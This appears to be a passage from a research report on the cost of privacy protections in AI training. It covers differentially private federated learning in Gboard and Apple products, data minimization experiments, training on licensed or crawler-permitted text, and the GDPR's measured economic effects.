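A direct test would be to pre-train a model with billions of parameters across a few sites, each with its own kind of text, and compare it with a model trained on the pooled text using the same amount of compute. None of the large runs described here included that comparison.

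## What do products that combine both protections lose?

Products that combine federated training with differential privacy seem to lose very little accuracy, but their models are tiny and few of the published tests include a fair unprotected baseline. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta all run federated training in real products. The best-documented case is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Its language models have only a few million parameters and run on the phone, where they suggest the next word and rank possible corrections. Google trains a separate model for each language and country on what people type, because web text alone produces worse suggestions.

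### Why Google can't sample phones at random

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from choosing batches at random. If attackers can't tell whether a record was in a given batch, each update reveals less about that record, and the developer can add less noise. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues explain in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) that if every batch is a random 1% of the data, an update needs roughly a hundredth of the noise for the same privacy guarantee.

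Phones don't allow this kind of sampling. They take part only while idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the number available varies with their owners' habits. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when exactly 1,000 are available. The server must either take all of them, which leaves no randomness to hide who took part, or stop and wait.

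### Noise that cancels out

Kairouz and colleagues designed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), a method that needs no random sampling. It relies on the fact that a model's parameters depend on the running total of all updates, so noise in a single update does little harm if the server later removes most of it.

The original version groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and draws one noise value per block. The total after seven rounds combines the blocks for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains three noise values instead of seven. After the eighth round, a single block covers all eight rounds, and its noise value replaces the earlier three.

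Over 2,000 rounds, the total never contains more than ten noise values. One phone's contribution enters up to 11 blocks, so each value has to be √11, or about 3.3, times as large as in a method that adds separate noise every round. The noise in the total is therefore at most √10 × 3.3, or about 10, times the noise in a single round of that method. With separate noise, it would reach √2,000, or about 45, times that amount. This assumes that each phone contributes once and that neither method samples at random.

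Most phones contribute more than once, and two contributions close together fall into many of the same blocks. A block with two contributions from one phone uses four times as much of the privacy budget as a block with one. Google therefore puts a timer on each phone to stop it from contributing again too soon. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the timer's effect in Spain, where about 4.2 million phones were eligible and 6,500 took part in each round. With perfect scheduling, each phone would contribute once every 647 rounds. A 24-hour timer kept a phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart, and a 144-hour timer raised the minimum to 526.

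Later versions cancel the noise more efficiently. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) compared several versions on Stack Overflow posts. At ε = 2, an improved form of the block method predicted 22.5% of next words correctly, and the best newer method predicted 23.2%.

### The budget in zCDP

Google states Gboard's privacy budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a measure designed for bell-curve noise. The budget is a number, ρ (rho), and smaller values again mean stronger protection. zCDP is convenient because the ρ values of separate releases can simply be added. Releasing one noisy total with noise multiplier σ gives a ρ of 1/(2σ²), and releasing two gives twice that. With Gboard's usual multiplier of 7, ρ is 11/98, or about 0.11, for a phone that contributes once and enters 11 blocks.

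The matching ε depends on δ. At the δ of 10⁻¹⁰ that Google uses, ε is roughly nine times the square root of ρ, which comes within about 10% of Google's own conversions:

| zCDP budget (ρ) | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 0.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.89 | 9.0 |
| 1.86 | 13.7 |

Because of the square root, cutting ρ to a third lowers ε by only about 40%.

These budgets protect everything one phone contributes, a much stronger guarantee than VaultGemma's protection of single text sequences at the same ε. However, each budget covers only one training run, and Xu and colleagues leave out the small privacy loss from choosing the training settings.

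### Live tests against unprotected models

Google launched its first Gboard model with a formal DP guarantee in 2022, for Spanish in Spain, with a zCDP budget of 0.81. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had deployed more than twenty such models, with budgets between 0.25 and 1.86. In live tests, they compared five of them with Gboard's previous neural networks, which Google had trained without DP. The picked rate is how often people choose a suggested word, and accuracy is how often a suggestion matches the word they finally type.

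| Model | zCDP budget | Approximate ε | Change in picked rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US | 1.31 | 11 | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 4.5 | −0.30% | +0.15% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.45 | 6 | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| English, India | 1.14 | 10 | +0.19% | +0.40% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 0.64 | 7.5 | −0.15% | +0.29% |

Accuracy rose slightly in every test, and the picked rate never changed by more than 0.4%. DP can't have improved accuracy by itself, so something else must differ between the old and new models. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, attribute the near-equal result for US English to better training settings and to pre-training on public web text, which saves about 1,000 rounds of training on phones. An unprotected model with the same improvements might have beaten the private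 one. The tests show that Google could add DP without making the keyboard noticeably worse, but they probably understate how much DP itself reduces performance.

In five European countries, the private networks replaced older models that don't use neural networks, and accuracy rose by 8% to 12%.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how many people use the keyboard. McMahan, Xu and Zhang used the same method to train Portuguese-language models for two countries. The model for Brazil, with about 16.6 million phones, launched at an ε of 1.2, and the one for Portugal, with about 830,000, launched at 8.2. With more phones, Google can include more of them in each round and still leave long gaps between each phone's contributions. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) describe how another Brazilian model got below an ε of 1.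 More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, and none contributed more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

By May 2025 Google had replaced all of Gboard's remaining federated language models with differentially private ones. The new Indonesian model, with an ε of 2.7, performed about as well as the earlier model without differential privacy.

### Moving the training back to the server

In October 2026 Google announced a system that no longer trains on the phones at all. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, use trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware that keeps data hidden from the server's operator and proves which program is processing it. The system works as follows:

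1. Google publishes the training program in a public log that outsiders can inspect.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data so that only the listed programs can read it, and uploads it once.
3. A separate service, which also runs in TEEs, hands out the decryption key only to a TEE that is running a listed program. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days.
4. The program trains the model with clipping and noise, and releases only the protected result.

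The raw data leaves the phone, which federated training was originally meant to avoid. Daly and colleagues still call this federated training because they now define the term by the control people keep over their data. In return, outsiders can check the DP guarantee, whereas users of the old system had to trust that Google's server added the noise.

The new system also reaches more people. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Each run used 19.5 million contributions (3,000 rounds of 6,500), an average of 2.3 per phone in the old system and 1.1 in the new one.

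Google then tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model from the new system had a zCDP budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use, so ε fell from about 7.5 to about 4. Training took three weeks instead of two months. People typed at the same speed as before and corrected words about as often.

Most of the privacy gain came from better scheduling. Since all the data arrives before training begins, the program can use each phone's data equally often and space its contributions as far apart as possible. In a comparison over 5,000 rounds, the old system used some phones up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The new system used no phone more than three times and kept at least 1,822 rounds between uses. For the same privacy budget of 0.232, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 before. Google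 could have reduced the noise and perhaps improved the suggestions, but in the live test it chose a smaller privacy budget instead.

Scheduling could improve further if the program hid which encrypted uploads it reads in each round. Google can currently see which ones are read, although not what they contain. Hiding the selection would again allow the random sampling that phones made impossible, so the same amount of noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee.

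This live test used a comparison model that already had DP, so it doesn't measure how much capability is lost to privacy protection. Daly and colleagues also tried only one configuration per model, and none of the models had more than 10 million parameters.

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of TEEs also has known weaknesses. One is side channels, which let an attacker infer what a program is processing from signs such as its timing. Because TEEs handle the text itself, a successful attack could be worse than one on the old server, which received only model updates. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google now combines TEEs with secure aggregation for usage statistics. This could make a single weakness less damaging.

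### Apple's app selection model

Apple has published a cleaner measurement, although it comes from a simulation. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) trained a model that selects the app to handle a spoken request, such as playing music. They trained the same network on the same 788,000 examples with and without protection, treating each example as if it came from a different device.

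| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, on pooled data | 85.6% |
| Federated with DP at ε = 2, 10,000 devices per round | 85.2% |
| Federated with DP at ε = 2, 1,000 devices per round | 83.0% |

With both protections, the model loses 0.4 points when 10,000 devices take part in each round. The 2.6-point loss with 1,000 devices is due to both noise and far less training data. Both runs lasted 500 rounds, so the larger run went through the examples about six times and the smaller one less than once.

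Ji and colleagues then trained the model on real devices and tested it for two weeks on about 15 million of them. The assistant asked people to choose between apps 15.6% less often than with the previous model, and completed 0.07% more tasks. Apple had trained the previous model on older data from its servers, and people's habits had changed since then. The researchers credit the improvement mainly to the newer data, so the test doesn't show how much the privacy protections reduced the model's performance. It does show a practical benefit of training on phones, where a company may get fresher data than it could collect centrally.

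### Would a large model lose as little?

These products are weak evidence about large models. Gboard's largest models have about a hundredth of VaultGemma's parameters, and VaultGemma is small. McKenna and colleagues found that 17 million parameters was the best model size for ten million people at ε = 1. Many of Gboard's populations are roughly that large, and its models are not far below that size. The match is approximate because Google also pre-trains its models on public text. Still, a keyboard company that trained a billion-parameter model from scratch on the same phones would probably lose much more capability.

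When training moves to servers, the model no longer has to fit in a phone's memory while it trains. According to Daly and colleagues, much larger models may still need trusted execution environments (TEEs) with graphics processors and faster connections between machines. These hardware improvements would not increase the number of keyboard users in Portugal.

Gboard's results are more encouraging for fine-tuning a large model already trained on public text. Chua and colleagues found a large loss on the Enron emails, but that dataset has few senders. The English Gboard model drew on 11.8 million uploads, about 650 times as many. With that many people, the noise needed to protect each one would do far less damage. Apparently no company has yet published a test with that many people on a model with billions of parameters.

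## What does data minimization cost?

A company that predicts people's tastes or decisions can often discard most of its personal data and lose only a little accuracy on average, although its predictions for some people get much worse. Language models trained only on text that their makers believe they are permitted to use have roughly matched other models of the same size and training budget. They do worse on some kinds of knowledge, and the gap could grow if developers run out of permitted text.

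Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that violations of the data minimization principle have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, but the law contains no method for determining how much data is necessary. Researchers have tried to make the principle measurable by treating a set level of performance as the purpose and looking for the least data that achieves it.

### Recommendations from fewer ratings

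In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega, Potash and colleagues tested data minimization on a system that recommends films. They used ratings from about 2,500 people in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings between 0.5 and 5 stars. The system had all the ratings from 70% of them. For the other 30%, it had only a few randomly chosen ratings per person and had to predict the rest.

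They tested two common algorithms. Nearest neighbors finds people who rated films similarly and averages their ratings. Matrix factorization describes every person and every film with 30 numbers and predicts ratings from how well the two sets of numbers match. The table shows the typical error in stars.

| Ratings seen per person | Share of the person's data withheld | Error, nearest neighbors | Error, matrix factorization |
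|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Withholding 99% of a person's ratings raised a recommender's error by 16% with nearest neighbors and 7% with matrix factorization. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the amount of data, because matrix factorization with one rating per person was more accurate than nearest neighbors with all of each person's ratings.

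These losses are small partly because other people's data made up for the missing ratings. The system still had every rating from 70% of its users, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if everyone withheld theirs. The algorithm may also have made little use of personal data. Matrix factorization ranked films equally well with one rating and with all of them, and Biega and colleagues suspect that it relied heavily on general tendencies, such as how popular a film is. A system that depends more on individual behavior could lose more.

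Some people also lost much more than the average. Results were least predictable for people with few ratings, and those whose recommendations had been most accurate tended to lose the most. For the nearest-neighbors algorithm, the characteristics examined, such as the number and variety of a person's ratings, explained at most about 10% of the differences in loss. A company would therefore struggle to predict whom minimization will hurt. It could discard much less data if it had to preserve quality for every user rather than on average, and the law doesn't specify which is required.

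### When to stop collecting

Biega and colleagues started with a full dataset and removed ratings, but a company that wants to avoid collecting unnecessary data has to decide when to stop before it knows how much more data would help. It can estimate this from a learning curve, which relates a model's error to the number of training records. These curves often follow a power law, so each further reduction in error takes many more records than the last.

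Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error after n records is

error (in %) = 10 + 300 / n^0.4.

The 10% is error that no amount of data removes.

| Records | Error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.9% |
| 10,000 | 17.5% |
| 100,000 | 13.0% |
| 500,000 | 11.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2% |

Going from 1,000 to 500,000 records lowers the error by about 17 percentage points, while the last 500,000 records lower it by only 0.4. If the company stops adding records once another 100,000 would lower the error by less than about 0.1 points, it stops at roughly 540,000.

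Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Collect a small batch of data.
2. Train the model on subsets of different sizes and fit a learning curve to the results.
3. Use the curve to estimate how much the next records would reduce the error.
4. Stop if the reduction is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise collect another batch.

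A single power law tends to overestimate the benefit of more data, so the researchers fitted three, one each for the early, middle and late parts of the curve. On a set of Google business reviews, someone who knew the whole curve would have stopped after collecting 41% of the data. The researchers' procedure stopped at 42%, and the same procedure with a single power law stopped at 61%.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. On a large sample of MovieLens ratings, the right stopping point moved from 13% of the data to 53% when the researchers lowered the required benefit per rating to a tenth of its earlier value. The percentage also depends on the size of the dataset. At one threshold, the right stopping point was 23% for a sample of 5,000 people and 79% for a sample of 1,000. The smaller sample had about a fifth as many ratings, so the two stopping points were much closer in number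 of ratings. A large company may therefore be able to discard most of its data, while a small one may need nearly all of its own.

A flat learning curve can be misleading about the rare cases in Feldman's theory of memorization. The last half of the data could contain the only examples of a rare disease, and removing them would hardly change the model's average performance. Biega and colleagues note that the GDPR's requirement that data be "adequate" may even oblige a company to collect more data about underrepresented groups.

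Shanmugam and colleagues found that predictions for a particular user could get worse as the system collected more ratings. In their tests, methods that requested only the most informative ratings needed less data overall but took most of it from a few people. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) argues that the necessary amount differs from user to user, so giving everyone the same limit may not be the best way to meet the legal requirement.

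### Does using less data protect people?

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to delete individual entries from records of a bank's telephone marketing campaign. The algorithm could, for example, keep one customer's age and another's job. A simple model's accuracy fell by 2% when 18.75% of the entries were left, and by 5% when 6.25% were left. However, privacy risk does not fall in proportion to the amount of data removed.

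They then tested whether an attacker who had a person's full record from another source could find the same person in the reduced dataset. For a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker nearly always succeeded even when about 80% of the data was gone, because the remaining values still formed a unique combination. The bank's customers were somewhat better protected, but for them too, deleting more data barely lowered the risk over some ranges. An attacker could also guess some of the deleted values from the remaining ones, since details such as age and income are related.

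Choosing deletions with privacy in mind worked better. When Ganesh and colleagues prioritized deleting the most distinctive features of the digits, the risk of identification fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) takes a similar approach to systems that detect unusual events on video. It measures how well the detector works on each reduced version of the video and how much private information that version reveals.

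The bank experiment also complicates the legal idea of necessary data. The researchers ran one algorithm five times, deleting 75% of the entries each time, and no two of the remaining datasets shared more than about a quarter of their entries. Many different small datasets were good enough, so hardly any entry was necessary. But the algorithm needed the full table to decide what to delete, so the result is better evidence for deleting data after training than for never collecting it.

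### Websites that refuse crawlers

Almost any text can serve the purpose of a general-purpose language model, so some developers instead use only text they consider permitted, based on website owners' wishes or copyright licenses. This restriction is broader than data minimization because it excludes novels and news articles that contain no private information, but it can admit openly licensed text that is full of personal details.

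Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a model loses if its developer respects these refusals. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, even if it had allowed them when the pages were copied. This removed 8% of the text. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the refusing sites and one without.

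The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and language, and the unfiltered model averaged 42.5%. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the unfiltered model averaged 0.3 points higher. Both differences are too small to matter. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had refused, also made almost no difference, with an average of 42.6%.

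One reason is that much of the refused text remains in the data through copies on other sites. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a passage of at least 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a New York Times article. After filtering, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the material. These copies help the model, but they also mean a refusal only partly achieves what the owner wanted. A person whose details appear on several sites would have the same problem.

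The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to mislead it. There was also a gap in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without certain refusing sites. Adding nine medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on claims about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding major news sites or math and science sites had no comparable effect on tests of those subjects.

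Some of the medical loss might be avoidable. One of the nine sites belongs to BioMed Central, which publishes research under an open license that lets anyone reuse it. A developer could respect the site's ban on crawling and still get many of the same papers from a public archive.

Two features of the experiment probably make the loss look smaller than it would be for some developers. First, both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison measures the effect of losing certain kinds of text but not of having less text overall. Second, FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that excludes sites that refuse crawling at the time of copying, so even the unfiltered model's training data never included sites that had always refused Common Crawl. A competitor that ignored every refusal would have more text than was available to either model.

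### Models trained on openly licensed text

Requiring an explicit license is much stricter than leaving out sites that refuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. The 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. After removing duplicates and low-quality text, they had 1.8 terabytes left for training.

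They first compared this collection with others by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. Averaged over the seven tests they list, the model trained on licensed text scored 39.2% and the one trained on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, scored 42.4%. (The paper gives averages of 40.8% and 43.7%, which seem to include an eighth test.) The two models were about equal on school science and MMLU. Nearly all the gap came from three tests of everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, for example, the licensed model scored 39.9% and the FineWeb model 48.2%.

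Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. People rarely attach a license to what they write about their daily lives. Such text is also especially likely to contain personal information, so copyright and privacy concerns may lead developers to exclude the same material.

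The larger test was Comma v0.1, a pair of seven-billion-parameter models. The table compares them with models of the same size that other developers trained on a similar number of tokens without requiring the text to be licensed. The averages cover eleven benchmarks, two of which measure programming.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | HellaSwag | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
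| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 34.8 | 19.9 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 77.6 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 45.8 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

At equal computation, Comma did about as well as the others overall. It was clearly better than LLaMA, MPT and Llama 2 at programming, for which a great deal of openly licensed code is available. But without the two programming tests, Comma v0.1-1T would average 58.9, compared with LLaMA's 59.9.

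The baselines date from 2023 and 2024, so Comma's developers could use later knowledge about how to filter and mix text. The comparison of identical small models, which showed a loss of about three points, is therefore better evidence of how much the license requirement reduces performance. Comma does show that a developer limited to licensed text in 2025 could match good models from two years earlier with the same computation.

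### What Apertus left out and how it scored

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, tested a milder rule at a much larger scale. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center trained Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They took these steps to limit what it learned:

- They removed sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages copied years earlier. This cost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They treated a site as permitted if they couldn't retrieve its robots.txt file.
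- They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, except in math and code, where automatic detection makes too many mistakes.
- They removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.
- They used a training method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens, about 2% of the total, so that the model doesn't learn to predict them. The gaps make it hard for the model to recite long passages.

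Goldfish prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model saw 128 times during training. It has the same aim as differential privacy but offers no guarantee, and it doesn't stop a model from learning a fact about a person and restating it in other words. Filters that remove personal details also catch only some kinds. Of the contact details that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, Apertus's filter would have caught only the email address. Kandpal and colleagues also removed phone numbers from most of the Common Pile, but not names.

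The next table compares Apertus with other models before any chatbot training. The first average covers six tests of general language understanding. The second covers seven tests of factual knowledge, including MMLU, and many of these seven are in several languages.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
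| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

Apertus 8B is competitive with Llama 3.1 8B, but Apertus 70B is well behind Llama 3.1 70B in factual knowledge. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus's MMLU score by only 3.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Llama 3.1. This could mean that missing text hurts larger models more, since they can learn more of the facts in it.

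Other explanations are at least as likely. Apertus spent about 40% of its training on languages other than English, which would lower its score on an English exam. It beat OLMo 2 32B, a model with fully public training data, by 57.0 to 50.6 on an exam covering 44 languages, despite losing to it on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Apertus on both, though, so language choice isn't the whole explanation. Apertus 70B also did slightly worse than Apertus 8B on school science and on questions about Switzerland. The same exclusions applied to both sizes, so something in the larger model's training may have worked less well.

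None of these scores isolates the effect of removing personal details, because the models differ in many other ways. The replacements take little from a model beyond the ability to supply someone's contact details. Deleting names or whole documents about people would be a much greater change and could affect the model's knowledge of history, politics and science.

### Does the cost grow?

The amount of permitted text depends mainly on whether sites that haven't objected count as having consented. The training data for Apertus excluded only sites that refused, which still left enough text for 15 trillion tokens of training. The Common Pile includes only text with an explicit license, and its 1.8 terabytes come to about 460 billion tokens if a token takes up four bytes. Training on as many tokens as Qwen3 8B was trained on would take almost 80 passes through that collection. Some sources were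 already repeated up to 16 times in training Comma v0.1-2T, and Kandpal and colleagues expect that less repetition would have given better results.

Qwen3 8B scored 14 points higher than Comma v0.1-2T, which has a similar number of parameters. Qwen3's developers used 18 times as many tokens and a newer training recipe, so the gap doesn't measure how much capability is lost to licensing restrictions. But a developer limited to the Common Pile couldn't close the gap with more computation alone, because they would run out of new text. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but training datasets have grown faster, from one trillion tokens for LLaMA in 2023 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

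Larger models may also lose more from each missing source. Fan and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions about New York Times articles. The unfiltered model answered 28.9% correctly and the filtered one 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Models this small learn too few specialist facts for us to estimate from them how many a large model would miss. The medical gap was clear after 1.7 trillion tokens of training but not after 100 billion, which suggests it grows as models learn more. On a wider set of factual questions, however, longer training made the gaps smaller. Fan and colleagues leave open what happens in larger models. Finding out would require a much larger pair of models, matched except that one is trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

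More refusals would reduce the supply further. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined websites in several countries and found that lists based on Common Crawl miss many refusals. Among Slovak sites, 2.9% of those on such a list refused AI training, compared with 4.8% of those not on it. These shares are still low but could rise quickly. In a sample from the Slovak registry, default settings chosen by website providers accounted for 30% of refusals, so a few companies could change the status of many sites at once.

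In the invented learning curve above, losing a random 8% of a million records raises the error by only 0.04 points, and losing half raises it by 0.4. But refusals are not random. Fan and colleagues found that the sites with the most refused text were concentrated in news, science and health. If most medical publishers refused, the loss in medicine could be large even if the total amount of text barely changed.

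Chatbot conversations and other records of how people use AI products are harder to replace than news stories. Copies of a news story withheld from training often remain on other sites, but a private conversation usually exists in only one place. Google's keyboard models made worse suggestions when trained on web text alone, which suggests that usage data is valuable. But many users ask similar things, so a model trained only on data from people who consent might learn most of what it could learn from everyone's. The recommender experiments support this for average performance, but they also suggest that people with unusual needs would lose the most if others like them opted out.

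## Have privacy laws slowed companies that build AI?

Because of the GDPR, European companies store less data and have slightly higher costs, but the main economic studies don't measure whether AI models got worse. The major privacy laws don't require differential privacy or federated training, so the large capability losses measured in VaultGemma and other privately trained models affect only developers who choose these techniques.

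### What the laws require

The GDPR requires "appropriate" safeguards and mostly leaves the choice of method to the company. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how this applies to AI. Ireland's authority had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous model.

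Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could obtain a person's training data, either from the model's parameters or by asking it questions, is "insignificant" for every person. Differential privacy is on a non-binding list of measures that regulators may consider. Developers may use other methods that protect people equally well, and using a listed method doesn't prove that a model is anonymous. The EDPB sets no maximum ε for differential privacy. VaultGemma's guarantee might not be enough by itself, because the EDPB's test applies to each person and the guarantee covers only single text sequences.

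A model that isn't anonymous can still be lawful. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which lets them use personal data without consent if they meet three conditions:

1. They have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. They need the personal data for it, and no less intrusive way would work.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest.

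The second condition makes lost capability legally relevant, because regulators are supposed to compare the planned use of personal data with less intrusive alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A developer could cite VaultGemma's 14-point deficit to argue that private pre-training isn't equally effective. A keyboard company would find that argument harder to make, because Google's private keyboard models work about as well as its earlier ones. The EDPB's test implies that developers may have to use a protection once it barely reduces a model's capability, though the EDPB doesn't draw this conclusion itself.

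Developers can improve their case on the third condition with extra safeguards. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving out websites that refuse crawlers, and waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object. The results for Apertus and similar models suggest that masking contact details and leaving out those websites reduce capability only slightly. Safeguards that the GDPR already requires, such as data minimization, don't count as extra.

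Regulators can fine developers who break the rules, and can also order them to erase part of a dataset, all of it, or the model itself if that is proportionate. A developer might then have to pay for a second training run, and comparisons of test scores don't include that cost.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is also strict on paper. It limits collection to the minimum the purpose requires, and it has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so companies depend more on consent. They may make reasonable use of public information unless the person refuses. The law lists encryption and de-identification as examples of security measures but does not require differential privacy or federated training.

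The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have their own. California requires companies' use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Maryland goes further and limits collection to what is needed for the product or service the customer requested. These state laws generally exempt lawfully public information, so they restrict training on customer records more than training on web pages. They don't require differential privacy or federated training.

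### Data storage and computing after the GDPR

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, with estimates revised in 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on companies' use of data. It uses the records of a large cloud-computing provider and covers 37,304 companies, a little under half of them European. Each company used data centers only in Europe or only in the United States, which made it fairly clear whether the GDPR applied to it.

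The researchers compared how much each group's cloud use changed after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. If, to use invented numbers, American companies' storage grew by 48% and European companies' by 10%, the Europeans would store about 26% less than if they had kept pace (1.10 / 1.48 ≈ 0.74), even though their storage had grown.

Two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 25.7% less data than comparable American ones and used 15.4% less computing.

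To help rule out other causes, Demirer and colleagues compared companies in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the law. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. The main comparison ended in March 2020 so that the pandemic would not distort it. The results were similar when they left out companies that used several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which rarely have their own servers. Differences in cloud prices didn't explain the results either.

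The researchers then estimated how much more expensive data would have to become to cause such a change. The average was 22.4%, which covers running costs such as security, record-keeping and the risk of fines. This had little effect on total costs:

| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in total running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Other services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
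| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose so little because data makes up only about 23% of companies' combined spending on data and computing, and they spend far more on staff, buildings and equipment. The increase still totals about €18.1 billion a year across the European companies in these industries.

Data costs rose less for large companies and for those that use a lot of computing relative to their data. Leading AI developers fit both descriptions, so the GDPR might affect them less than it affects a small software company. But the study excludes multinational companies, and therefore most of the largest AI developers. Its main comparison also ends before large language models became major products.

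A company that stores 26% less data doesn't necessarily have worse models. Much of what companies keep in the cloud is never used for training, and the GDPR may have led them to delete records they didn't need. Even if all of it were training data, the effect on a model's error would depend on how much remained. On the invented learning curve from the previous section, losing a random 26% of the records raises the error by about 0.15 percentage points if the company started with a million records, and by about one point if it started with 10,000.

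### Apps and venture investment

Two other studies found larger effects, on the number of new products and on investment. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

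This study is less able to rule out other causes. The store offers much the same apps in Europe and elsewhere, so the researchers had no clean group of unaffected apps and relied mainly on comparing the periods before and after the law. If Google removed more low-quality apps at the same time, the study could mistake that for an effect of the GDPR. The estimated benefit to consumers also excludes any gains in privacy.

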